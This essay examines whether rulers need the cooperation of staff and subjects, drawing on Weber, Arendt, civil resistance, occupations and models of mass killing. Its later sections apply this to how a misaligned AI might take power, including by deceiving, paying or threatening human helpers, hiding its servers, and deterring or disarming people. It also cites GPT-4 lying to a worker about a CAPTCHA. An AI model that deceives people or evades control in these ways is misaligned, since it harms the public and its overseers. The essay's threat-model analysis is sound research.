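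Hume thought the sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome could drive "harmless subjects, like brute beasts", whatever they thought of him, but needed the good opinion of his mamluks (slave soldiers) or praetorian guards. Egypt's mamluks murdered their sultan in 1250 and took the country for themselves. In 193 the praetorians killed the emperor Pertinax and sold his office to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. Julianus lasted about nine weeks, because the praetorians would not fight for him when a rival general marched on Rome.

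In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber gave a general reason to expect such collapses. If only material interest ties the staff to their chief, the arrangement is fairly unstable, presumably because someone else can offer more. Habit, affection and ideals help, but Weber thought even all of these together were not reliable enough. Normally, he thought, the staff also believe in the chief's legitimacy. They may believe that he holds his office legally, that tradition entitles him to it, or that he has extraordinary personal gifts, which Weber called charisma.

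Weber presented this as a lesson from experience and didn't count cases. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that pay and social honour also bind the staff, and that fear and hope are powerful motives for obedience. So he gives good reason to think that belief in legitimacy makes a staff more dependable, but less reason to think that no staff could hold together without it.

Weber also argued that the subjects' beliefs hardly matter if the subjects are helpless and the staff plainly share the chief's interests against them. The chief can then drop even the pretence of legitimacy toward them, but he still needs some basis for his authority over the staff.

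In *Reflections on Violence*, later expanded into the book *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) also argued from the history of revolutions that a government's advantage in weapons lasts only while soldiers and police obey. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, so weapons can't explain why some rebels win. When soldiers and police stopped obeying in Hungary in 1956, arms passed to the rebels within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see General Massu, the victor of the Battle of Algiers, and other generals. Arendt thought he needed their support and had to win it with concessions rather than commands.

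By power, Arendt means people's ability to act together, so her best-known claim, that power can never grow out of the barrel of a gun, is partly true by definition. She accepts that a gun can produce instant and perfect obedience. She also says that slavery, the most despotic domination she knew of, rested on organised solidarity among the masters, whom the slaves always outnumbered. The masters needed support only from one another, not from the slaves.

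### Farmers and taxpayers

Rulers have to feed their guards, so most of them need something from people who work. In another essay, Hume observed that the sultan could take any individual's life and fortune but could not impose a new tax, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but would run a risk if he attacked individuals. Hume attributed such limits to opinion. The number of people who have to act probably matters too. An executioner and a few guards can kill one man, but a new tax brings in little unless thousands of people hand over part of what they own.

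In *Waging Nonviolent Struggle*, the American political scientist Gene Sharp sets out a theory of resistance based on this dependence. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All of them depend on people's cooperation, so people can cut them off by withdrawing it. Sharp doesn't assume that the ruler will have a change of heart, because a strike causes losses whether or not the government agrees with the strikers. In that respect, a complete strike is closer to Schelling's brute force than to a threat, because if nobody digs coal, the ruler has none, whatever he decides.

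Sharp's theory has a gap, though, because a population has power that its individual members lack. Miners can stop the coal supply if they all stay at home. One miner who stays at home loses his wages, may go to prison, and makes almost no difference to the supply. A ruler can therefore survive without much willing support if he makes it dangerous enough to be the first to refuse. Sharp also counts obedience out of fear as cooperation that people could withhold. So even if his theory is correct, it shows that rulers need people to act in certain ways, but not what those people have to believe.

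In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described paying taxes without direct supervision as quasi-voluntary compliance. It is voluntary because taxpayers choose to pay, but only "quasi" because the state punishes the evaders it catches. Levi argued that people tend to pay if they are confident that the ruler will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too.

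A simple example shows why a ruler would value this. Suppose the tax is 100 coins, and anyone caught evading it must pay the tax plus a fine of 200. Someone who cares only about money will evade unless the chance of getting caught is at least one in three. Few governments could inspect a third of all households every year. But if most people pay as long as their neighbours do, the collector can concentrate on the few who don't.

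Levi's conditions concern performance and fairness, so a merchant who regards the king as a usurper may still pay for a navy that protects his cargo if his competitors are paying too. If the conditions fail, the king can still collect some taxes by hiring more inspectors, but he gets less for the effort and depends more on his staff.

### When people stop cooperating

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested how effectively people can resist rulers by withdrawing cooperation. They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede, and classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns fully succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Campaigns for secession nearly always failed, whether violent or nonviolent.

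They attributed the difference mainly to participation. Far more people can join a boycott than a guerrilla band, and the average nonviolent campaign had about four times as many members as the average violent one. A large and varied crowd also has more connections to the ruler's staff. Soldiers are more likely to hesitate if the protesters may include their relatives and aren't shooting at them. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

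Two of their cases illustrate this. In the Philippines in 1986, the defence minister and a senior general turned against President Marcos after a fraudulent election. Huge crowds surrounded their camps, the troops sent to crush the revolt held back, and Marcos fled within days. In Burma in 1988, strikes and demonstrations spread through most of the country, but the army stayed largely loyal, killed a great many people and kept power. The Burmese withdrew at least as much of their labour as the Filipinos did, so the more obvious difference is whether the soldiers stayed loyal.

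These figures are better evidence that governments with overwhelming force often fall to unarmed people than they are of how much the choice of method matters. Organisers may take up arms because the government has already crushed peaceful protest, or stay peaceful because they can see that the army is wavering, so nonviolence might not have doubled the violent campaigns' chances. Many campaigns also mix methods, so someone has to decide which was the main one.

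Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth's 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* found that fewer than 34 percent had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65 percent in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 percent. Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned how to handle protests, and that recent campaigns were smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations. If Sharp is right about how resistance works, this reliance is a serious weakness, because a Sunday march takes nothing from the ruler, unlike a port strike, which costs him revenue.

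### People the ruler can do without

A strike can pressure a ruler only by depriving him of something he wants. Ralph Summy, writing in the nonviolent tradition, discussed this limit in a 1994 essay on ruthless opponents, later collected in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence* (1996). Summy thought that a ruler who needed nothing from his victims could be just as ruthless as one who regarded them as subhuman, though he added that both causes were present in most cases.

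Johan Galtung, a founder of peace studies, had proposed a way round the problem, which he called the great chain of nonviolence. If the oppressor doesn't care about the victims, the victims can look for a person or group closer to him who does, and who can put pressure on him or on someone closer still. Galtung was mainly concerned with social and psychological distance. Summy extended the idea to material dependence, arguing that people who have no hold over the ruler can appeal to people who do, or even coerce them.

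Summy saw such a chain in the American opposition to the Vietnam War, which Mack had also stressed. The American government needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists, so they had no cooperation to withdraw. They won partly because of opposition among the American voters and soldiers on whom that government did depend.

He interpreted the American civil rights movement in the same way. He thought black southerners had little economic hold over local white authorities, so they appealed to northerners, who put pressure on the national government. This understates what black southerners could do themselves. In Montgomery, Alabama, they made up most of the bus company's passengers, and their boycott of 1955–56 badly hurt its income. But the city held out for over a year, and the buses desegregated only after a Supreme Court ruling, so outside help mattered even where the protesters had some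 leverage.

The 1953 strike at Vorkuta, a complex of Soviet labour camps in the Arctic, shows how striking workers can win the cooperation of guards. Summy describes 250,000 prisoners holding out for more than three months, though most histories describe a much smaller and shorter strike. The prisoners had some leverage because the state wanted their labour. According to Summy, they also won the sympathy of their Russian guards, who slipped in supplies and carried leaflets between the camps. The authorities then brought in soldiers from the far east of the Soviet Union who didn't speak Russian. The strikers ran short of food and fuel and gave in, though they won some of their demands.

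Replacing the guards was an easy way to deal with a dangerous strike. The authorities only needed soldiers whom the prisoners could not talk to, and didn't have to persuade the prisoners of anything or find new miners. The strike's outcome also depended on how long each side could manage without the other, and the prisoners were at a disadvantage because they relied on the camp for food.

Arendt had little confidence in nonviolence against an opponent willing to kill without limit. She thought that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the result would have been massacre and submission. But Bernstein points out in *Violence* that she also praised Denmark as a successful example of nonviolent resistance to the Nazis. In 1943 Danes helped most of the country's Jews escape by boat to Sweden, after a German official leaked the date of the planned arrests. The Nazis wanted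 nothing from Danish Jews, but they did want Danish food and a quiet occupation, and they relied on officials who were not wholly reliable. The rescue is an example of Galtung's chain, though it was also helped by Sweden being close enough to reach in a fishing boat.

### Conquerors and the economies they captured

Even when an occupier needs the population, people may not be able to bear the consequences of refusing to cooperate. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argues that ruthless conquerors can extract a great deal from industrial societies by repressing opposition and making people collaborate. He was disputing the view that modern nationalism turns every conquest into a quagmire. He examined German rule in Belgium and northern France in the First World War and in much of Europe in the Second, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire,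 and Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

Liberman thought economic development made this easier. A modern economy gives an occupier more means of pressure and repression, and its people have stronger reasons to keep working. A factory worker in an occupied city, for example, needs wages and a ration card and can't easily retreat to a farm in the mountains. He suggested that a conquered industrial country was worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. But conquest could still be unprofitable if the occupier was unwilling to be harsh enough, the country was too poor, or the occupation was too short.

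France is the best-documented case because Germany billed it for the occupation. The armistice obliged France to cover the occupation's costs, and Germany set the charge at 400 million francs a day, far above the real cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts the payments at 36.8 percent of French national output in 1941 and 55.5 percent in 1943. Over the whole occupation they came to 111 percent of France's 1939 output, not counting goods the Germans seized.

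Germany then spent these francs in France, where it could order goods from a factory and pay the owner in full with money taken from the French state. Owners and workers thus had an ordinary commercial reason to supply an army they regarded as an enemy. The Vichy government, under Marshal Pétain, raised about 30 percent of the money through taxes, borrowed 36 percent, and created the remaining 34 percent. Creating money reduced what people's savings could buy, so it took wealth from them without anyone having to collect it.

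Foreign countries covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, and by 1943 half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort, according to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War*. Some people evaded control, and in the Netherlands hidden production came to about 20–25 percent of farm output. But Scherner and White judge that such evasion did not greatly hinder the occupiers. Liberman likewise attributed the decline of the occupied economies to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance.

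Vichy France complicates the argument that rulers don't need legitimacy. In 1940 many French people thought Pétain was entitled to rule them, although most did not think Germany was. Germany may therefore have benefited from his legitimacy. Arendt observed that invaders quickly look for a local government to support them, and she took this as a sign that it is hard to rule by violence alone.

Occupations of other countries suggest that a respected local government was not essential. The Dutch queen and her ministers had fled to London, and a German commissioner ran the Netherlands through the existing civil service. In Norway the Germans installed Vidkun Quisling, whose name became a word for traitor. Yet Liberman found that Germany exploited both countries at a higher rate than it exploited France. The Danes kept their own king and government for the first three years, but delivered only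 about a tenth of their industrial output, while France and the Netherlands delivered between a third and a half. Denmark mostly supplied food, so the industrial figure understates its contribution. The occupiers still needed Dutch and Norwegian officials to do their jobs, and many did so from habit, for their salaries, or because they thought chaos would be worse.

The Ruhr is a useful test case because workers there did refuse to cooperate. French and Belgian troops occupied this German coal region in January 1923 to collect reparations, and miners and railwaymen stopped working for them. Like the prisoners at Vorkuta, the strikers needed someone else to feed them, and the government in Berlin printed money to support them. The government gave up in September, as the currency collapsed, and the occupiers then got their coal.

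In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, Alex Danchev asked whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza. It plainly did not pay much, but none of these was a rich industrial society, so they are weak counterexamples to Liberman's argument. A more serious limitation is that the German occupations of Western Europe lasted only about four or five years, and many people at first expected Germany to win. The occupations show that a hated conqueror can get a large part of an economy's output for some years, but not that it could do so for generations, or that it could make people invent things and start businesses as readily as they would for themselves.

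### Arendt's exception

In every case so far, the ruler had human guards. Someone had to arrest the Ruhr strikers, surround the camps at Vorkuta and threaten the Dutch civil servants. Arendt thought no government had ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She made one exception for robot soldiers, which she wrote might remove the human factor completely and let one man with a push button "destroy whomever he pleases".

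In 1969 Hannah Arendt quoted a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete within a very few years. That was far too early, but *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Roger Berkowitz, 2022) applies her passage on robot soldiers to authoritarian governments with AI.

Arendt concedes that a ruler's need for loyal soldiers depends on the weapons available so far, and that technology could end it. Machines would have no relatives in the crowd, and strikers could not win their sympathy, so resistance would lose its most common means of bringing down governments. It might still work against whoever builds, repairs and directs the machines. A ruler who needed a thousand technicians instead of a hundred thousand soldiers would have fewer people to please, but he would still depend on them.

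Arendt concedes less about rule, because her man with the button only destroys people. He would still need farmers if he wanted a harvest. Her remark about guns suggests that the machines could frighten farmers into working, as human guards have often done. But a machine that can only shoot can't tell which farmer has hidden part of his crop, and Arendt counted informers as well as police among the people a tyrant needs.

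## What does it take to kill, disable or ignore a population instead of ruling it?

Some conquerors have wanted land but had little use for the people living on it. Settlers in North America and Australia are the best-known examples, and probably the closest human parallel to an AI that wants resources and doesn't care whether anyone obeys it.

### Settlers who wanted land

In India, the British made money mostly by taxing and employing the people who lived there, but in Australia they wanted the land itself. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory on this difference. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), he argued that settlers broke up native societies and set up their own on the land they took. He called this a logic of elimination and distinguished it from genocide, though it has sometimes led to genocide. Settlers could also clear land by driving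 people onto reserves, or weaken a people's claim to it by taking the children and raising them as whites.

When settlers first arrived, they generally tried to get native people to work for them. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) says they mostly gave up before long, except in a few industries such as Spanish mining in the Andes and cattle farming in Australia. They didn't want to rely on people they were trying to remove. Native captives could also escape easily because they had friends and relatives all around them. Large numbers of captives died of diseases the settlers had brought.

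Wolfe's best evidence is that colonists' opinion of the same people depended on where those people were. In Fiji, colonists considered Fijians useless as workers and brought in South Asian labourers. Planters in Queensland, who didn't want to rely on local Aboriginal people, shipped in Fijians and found them good workers. Bienville, the founder of New Orleans, suggested exchanging local Indians for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean, because the Indians could not escape from an island and the Africans would be too afraid of the Indians around Louisiana to run away.

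Settlers who got rid of one population usually had to control another. In the 1830s, the United States expelled some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws from the South, largely to make room for cotton. Planters then moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved black people onto the land. Because they could make these people obey, the planters did not need the obedience of those who had been expelled. Wolfe points out that slave owners took care to keep their slaves alive, though not out of kindness, and that the enslaved population kept growing after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808.

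The theory is hard to test because Wolfe counts assimilation as a form of elimination, so almost any policy towards native people can seem to confirm it. But South Africa is a useful contrast with the United States. White settlers there took most of the land but kept Africans working on their farms and in their mines. Black South Africans remained the majority, and by the 1980s their strikes were one of the most effective weapons against apartheid. Native Americans never had comparable leverage over the American economy.

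### When killing pays

Economists have modelled a similar choice in civil wars. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) asked why a group that has already won would kill or expel some of the losers. In their model, two groups fight for control of a government funded by taxes on people's work and by resources such as oil that need little labour. The winner has to share some of this revenue with the losers, and decides how many of them to kill or expel. The model treats killing and expulsion alike because both reduce the number of people with a claim on the revenue.

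The winner's choice depends on these quantities:

- **Nᵢ, Nⱼ and N** are the numbers of winners, losers and people in total.
- **b and t** are what each person produces and the rate at which the government taxes it.
- **E** is the income from natural resources.
- **λ** is how close the losers' share of revenue comes to an equal share per head, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (fully equal). Fear of another rebellion, a commitment to democracy or foreign pressure can all raise it.
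- **M** is the number of losers whom the winners kill or expel. Its upper limit is the point at which other countries would step in.

The winners' total income is then

U(M) = (1 − t)bNᵢ + [1 − λ(Nⱼ − M)/(N − M)] × [tb(N − M) + E]

The first term is what the winners keep of their own earnings, which killing doesn't affect. The second is their share of government revenue. Killing losers raises the winners' share but reduces the taxes that the government collects. The effect of one more death on the winners' income is

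dU/dM = λNᵢE/(N − M)² − (1 − λ)tb

Without resource income, the winners gain nothing from killing and only lose money. With resource income, the gain from each further death grows as fewer people remain, while the loss stays the same, so the winners will either kill as many people as they can or kill nobody. Getting rid of the whole losing group is profitable if λ is larger than the share of government revenue that comes from taxing work.

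Suppose a country has 60 winners and 40 losers, each person pays 1 coin in tax, oil brings in 120 coins, and each loser is due half of an equal share of the total. If the winners kill nobody, they get 176 of the 220 coins. If they kill 10 losers, they get 175, so a small massacre loses them money. If they kill all 40, they get 180. The table shows how these results change with oil income and people's productivity.

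| Government revenue before any killing | Winners get, if they kill nobody | Winners get, if they kill all 40 losers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from taxes, no oil | 80 | 60 |
| 100 from taxes, 120 from oil | 176 | 180 |
| 300 from taxes, 120 from oil | 336 | 300 |

In the last row, people are three times as productive, and the winners would lose more in taxes by killing them than they would save by not having to share. A government that depends on its people's work for revenue therefore has a selfish reason to keep them alive, and oil weakens that reason.

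In the model, owing the losers a larger share can give the winners a reason to kill them. If the losers in the middle row were due only a fifth of an equal share, the winners would get about 202 coins without killing anyone, and killing would no longer leave them better off. Foreign pressure to treat a minority better could therefore make a bad government more likely to kill that minority, unless the same countries would also intervene to stop a massacre.

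Esteban and colleagues illustrate the model with Darfur, where militias backed by the Sudanese government began killing and expelling people in 2003. Estimates of the dead ranged from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people had to flee. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, productivity was low, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had led people to expect elections.

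The broader data partly support them. Between 1960 and 2000, 50 of 152 civil wars included mass killings, but none of the 23 wars between states did. The model's explanation is that people in a defeated foreign country have no claim on the winner's budget. In the published version of the article, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) report that data on countries and on ethnic groups confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds.

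Oil can also cause wars and pay for armies, so its association with mass killing doesn't prove that governments kill to avoid sharing it. The evidence on poverty is mixed too. The working paper cites research by Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat that found the highest risk of mass killing at middle incomes rather than the lowest. Some of the worst killers, such as the Khmer Rouge, don't fit the pattern. The regime had little resource wealth and depended on rice grown by Cambodians, but it killed or starved perhaps a fifth of them.

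Still, the model shows how a ruler's incentives change when people's work stops mattering. Suppose machines did so much that taxes on human labour supplied only 1 percent of revenue. Then a duty to give the losers even 2 percent of an equal share would make getting rid of them profitable. But if the ruler owed them nothing, λ would be zero and the ruler would gain nothing by killing them. An independent and indifferent AI might therefore leave people alone, provided they couldn't threaten it and weren't living on something it wanted. The Cherokees had no claim on the American budget, but the United States removed them from land that would grow cotton.

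### Killing to win a war

*Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2016) describes mass killing as something groups in power plan and typically carry out at the end of a civil war. Governments also kill civilians to win wars. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. Among guerrilla wars, the risk was much higher if the guerrillas had strong active support from civilians or seriously threatened the government.

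Their explanation is that guerrillas are harder to find than the villages that feed them. In Guatemala in the early 1980s, the army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages that it suspected of helping rebels, and a truth commission later attributed 626 massacres to state forces. Destroying a village's crops was brute force in Schelling's sense, because it deprived the guerrillas of food regardless of what anyone decided. It was also coercion, because it frightened other villages. The army then made hundreds of thousands of village men serve in patrols against the rebels.

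The Guatemalan government wanted to rule these people, unlike a settler who wanted their land, and it killed many of them because it could not get enough of them to obey. Strong actors often fail to obtain obedience, but this case makes that fact less reassuring. A government that fails may give up, as France did in Algeria, or it may decide that it can do without the people resisting it. Resistance protects people best when the stronger side would lose a lot by killing them.

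Strong support for guerrillas may be partly a result of the violence rather than a cause of it, since villagers may support them because the government was already killing people. The study also concerns when governments resort to mass killing, not how often it wins the war for them.

### Killers need staff

The model of civil war leaves out the difficulty that most concerned Hume and Arendt, which is that someone has to find the victims, guard them and shoot them. It assumes that each group acts as one and that the winners lose nothing by killing except production.

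The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda relied on soldiers and militias, but also on local officials who passed on orders and neighbours who knew which families were Tutsi. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the killing. In Butare, in the south, the prefect opposed the massacres and largely held them off for nearly two weeks, until the government dismissed him. The killing there then became some of the worst in the country.

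Germany met a more lasting refusal in Bulgaria, its ally, in 1943. Bulgarian authorities rounded up more than 11,000 Jews in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that they occupied, and handed them over to be killed. They were about to do the same in Bulgaria itself, where some 48,000 Jews lived, when members of parliament and church leaders protested. The government backed down. Germany had been counting on Bulgarian police and trains, and did not deport Bulgaria's Jews itself.

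Those who order mass killings have often found people to carry them out quite easily, though. In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward at first. The battalion set aside some men who could work and shot about 1,500 other people that day. Christopher Browning, who reconstructed the massacre in *Ordinary Men* (1992), thought most of the policemen were not fanatics, and explained their participation largely by deference to authority and reluctance to leave the dirty work to their comrades. So humans who order mass killings need their staff to cooperate, but may not need them to be very enthusiastic.

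Killers don't strictly need their victims' cooperation, but in practice they often try to get it. In September 1941, posters ordered the Jews of Kyiv to assemble with their documents and warm clothes, and many thought the Germans were going to resettle them. The Germans shot more than 33,000 people at Babi Yar in two days. By April 1943, the Jews who remained in the Warsaw ghetto knew that deportation meant death, and a small number of badly armed fighters held out for nearly a month while the Germans burned the ghetto building by building. Deceiving the victims had made the killing much easier, but the Germans could continue without it.

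An AI with enough reliable machines would not need the policemen or the posters. Without enough machines, it would have to recruit people or trick them into helping, and it could choose not to tell them what they were helping with. Whether it could kill everyone is a separate question about physical capabilities rather than obedience.

### People in the way

A population can also suffer badly because someone wants to use the land it lives on. In 2000, the World Commission on Dams estimated that large dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. The builders wanted water and electricity, and needed most of these people only to leave or fail to stop the work.

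Villagers on the Narmada river in India campaigned so effectively against the Sardar Sarovar dam that the World Bank, which was lending money for it, commissioned an independent review. The review was critical, and India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993. The Supreme Court later halted construction for several years. Both interventions are examples of Galtung's "great chain of nonviolence". But India could pay for the dam without the Bank, and the court eventually let the work go on, so the government finished the dam.

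Adam Bales examines whether something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. Bales distinguishes power *over* people from power *to* do things. If one person has illegitimate power over another, the other is worse off by definition. But a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and everyone else gains as well. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is only about power to do things. Even if it is right, concluding that people will lose power requires further premises, which differ for each kind of disempowerment.

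An AI might want to dominate people because it could use their labour or because they might shut it down. In that case, its abilities have to fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it can do the work better itself and has nothing to fear from them. He notes that AI might pass through this zone as it improves, but the zone might not exist if any system strong enough to control people would already be too strong to have a use for them.

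An AI could incapacitate people by taking the land and energy they need for food and shelter, even if they were neither useful nor dangerous to it. Whether it would do so depends largely on how many resources its goal can use. A stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade in the next minute needs very few, but a system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or for how long, could always use more. To leave people with almost nothing, an AI would need a goal of this second kind and enough power to take practically everything.

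Under less extreme assumptions, people might keep much of what they have. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans retain most of Earth while AIs take over the rest of the galaxy. Human civilisation could flourish on Earth, but people would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy. The AIs might leave Earth alone because they cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons that could survive a first attack and deter the AIs from seizing it.

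Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting these is speculative. He lists ten claims the arguments rely on, including that AIs will have unlimited goals and that force will serve them better than trade. He says that not all the claims have to be true and that some are likely to be true or false together, so multiplying ten separate probabilities would give too low a number. For example, a system far more capable than people would also be more likely to get its way by force. But he is right that people who predict total loss often argue for AI's power and then take humanity's powerlessness for granted.

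Bales's conclusion is also about extreme cases. A much weaker AI with no ambition to take over the galaxy might still be able to ruin one country's water supply. He acknowledges that many systems with modest needs could together take what people require, as locusts strip a field although each eats little.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people make choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. Firms need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

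If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, this second restraint would weaken. A firm that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals. Each replacement could seem sensible on its own. A government that then funded itself by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content. People could still vote, but the authors expect trouble in one institution to spread to others. Wealth that no longer depended on people could influence laws and the media, which would weaken people's ability to correct the economy.

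This is close to the effect of oil in the model of civil war, since in both cases a government gets an income that doesn't depend on most people's work. Existing oil states suggest that such an income is dangerous but doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and still is one. Kuwait doesn't tax its citizens' wages, gives most working citizens government jobs, and spends heavily on its citizens. Migrants do most of the private-sector work there but have far fewer rights, so institutions don't always favour the people whose work they need. The migrants have little leverage, partly because employers can replace any one of them with another, whereas the ruling family needs the citizens' political support.

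Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. Rich democracies spend a great deal on people who have stopped working, because those people vote and because workers have parents and expect to grow old. People can therefore keep some power after they stop being economically useful. But workers still pay for and staff the institutions that protect pensioners, so this is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

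Legitimacy gives little protection against this process. A conqueror has to worry that people will reject his right to rule, but here the government might be the one they elected and still believe in. They might go on obeying it for years after it had lost most of its reasons to pay attention to them. For a while, the process would also need managers to choose the systems and engineers to install them. They would be making small commercial decisions, and nobody would need to ask them to give up control of the future.

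### Disarming people once or deterring them for ever

An AI that wanted to be left alone would have to stop people from interfering if they still could. It might destroy their means of resistance, or leave those means intact and threaten to respond if anyone used them. Only the threat seems to depend on what people choose, though the difference is less clear over a longer period.

Rome tried to disarm Carthage in 149 BC by demanding its weapons. Hoping to be spared, the Carthaginians handed over armour for 200,000 men and 2,000 catapults, according to the ancient historian Appian. The Romans then told them to leave the city and settle inland. The Carthaginians refused, turned their temples into workshops and made weapons day and night, with the women giving their hair for catapult ropes. Rome took the city after a three-year war, burned it and sold the survivors into slavery.

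The first disarmament took little effort because the Carthaginians carried it out themselves, but they stopped complying once they saw that it would not save them. They also still had the craftsmen and knowledge to rearm. The second took much more effort, but it lasted because it removed the people as well as the weapons. Disarmament without destruction on this scale usually needs supervision. After the First World War, the Allies limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and no air force. Germany evaded the limits even while Allied inspectors were in the country, partly by training pilots secretly in the Soviet Union. The inspectors left in 1927, and by 1935 Germany was rearming openly.

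Keeping watch in this way could still be worthwhile for an actor that doesn't want to kill people. If rebuilding takes people twenty years and destroying their work takes an afternoon, the actor doesn't need anyone's obedience to keep them weak. But if they could rebuild in a month in places it couldn't see, it would have to search homes and workshops or find informers, which would bring it close to ruling them.

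Bales suggests that an AI might make people harmless just by keeping a few dangerous technologies from them, as governments do with some technologies today. How easy this would be depends on the technology. A few large factories make nearly all the most advanced computer chips, and an attacker could wreck them without anyone's consent, but an AI that still needed new chips would be cutting off its own supply. An AI couldn't destroy copies of software or knowledge of biology this way, because too many people in too many places have them.

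Deterrence lets the AI avoid the burden of attacking, but the threat has to keep working. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone will ignore it, the chance of that happening at least once in a century is about 63 percent. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the risk stays constant and that one year doesn't affect the next. A failure might also be minor, but if a single failure could destroy the AI, the AI would have good reason to prefer a more permanent solution.

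The AI would also have to deter millions of people who don't act together. It would probably do this by threatening governments, which would then have to stop their own citizens from attacking it or building a rival. The AI would therefore need those governments to remain able to rule. It would benefit from their police and whatever legitimacy they had, much as Germany benefited from Pétain's legitimacy. If it destroyed a government's means of control to weaken the country, there might be nobody left who could keep the population in line.

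Deterrence is much easier if the AI needs it only briefly. At the same 1 percent risk of failure a year, a threat that has to last two years fails only about 2 percent of the time. An AI that expected to become invulnerable soon could accept that risk and leave people armed in the meantime, especially if it still needed them to run the power stations.

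## Would a misaligned superintelligence need people's cooperation on its way to power?

An AI whose goal requires nobody's obedience might still need many people's help to achieve it. Settlers in Australia could manage without Aboriginal labour partly because ships kept bringing tools, animals and more settlers from Britain. A misaligned AI would have no home country to supply it, so at first it would depend on the people it was acting against to make its chips, run the power stations and replace failed parts. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR and a technology journalist, Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. The dispute is about whether this dependence would stop an AI or only slow it down.

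### Paying, deceiving and replacing people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that needing people's cooperation would only slow a misaligned superintelligence down. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI on the internet doesn't need hands of its own because it can reach billions of people to do physical work for it.

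AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to AI safety, gives an argument for expecting such an AI to win. We can't predict which moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will make against an amateur, but we can predict that he will win. The world offers far more possible moves than a chessboard, so a much better strategist should find more ways to win in it. It could make money, persuade people, break into computers, copy itself and invent weapons, all at once. But the analogy leaves out the difficulty that Elkus stressed. Carlsen has full control over his pieces, while an AI that worked through people would depend on helpers who had their own plans and might misreport the situation.

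Holden Karnofsky's version of the argument, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, requires only human-level ability. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. If a company trained the first system that could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and work out how to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, skilled and fast-growing population on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

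People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for property where nobody would switch them off, and to get it through human allies. Some people would help for money, some because the AIs had deceived or threatened them, and some because the AIs had promised, perhaps sincerely, to treat them well after taking charge. The AIs might also appear to be doing their ordinary work for the company that owned the servers. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs would want to defeat humanity and would work together, so his case is about what they could do if they tried.

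None of these helpers has to believe that the AI is entitled to anything. A landlord, for example, might rent a warehouse to a company simply because it has good credit. There are small precedents for both payment and deceit. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, after discussing with it what it would do with the money, though a human developer looked after the funds. A year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, though its testers had set up the task and helped it.

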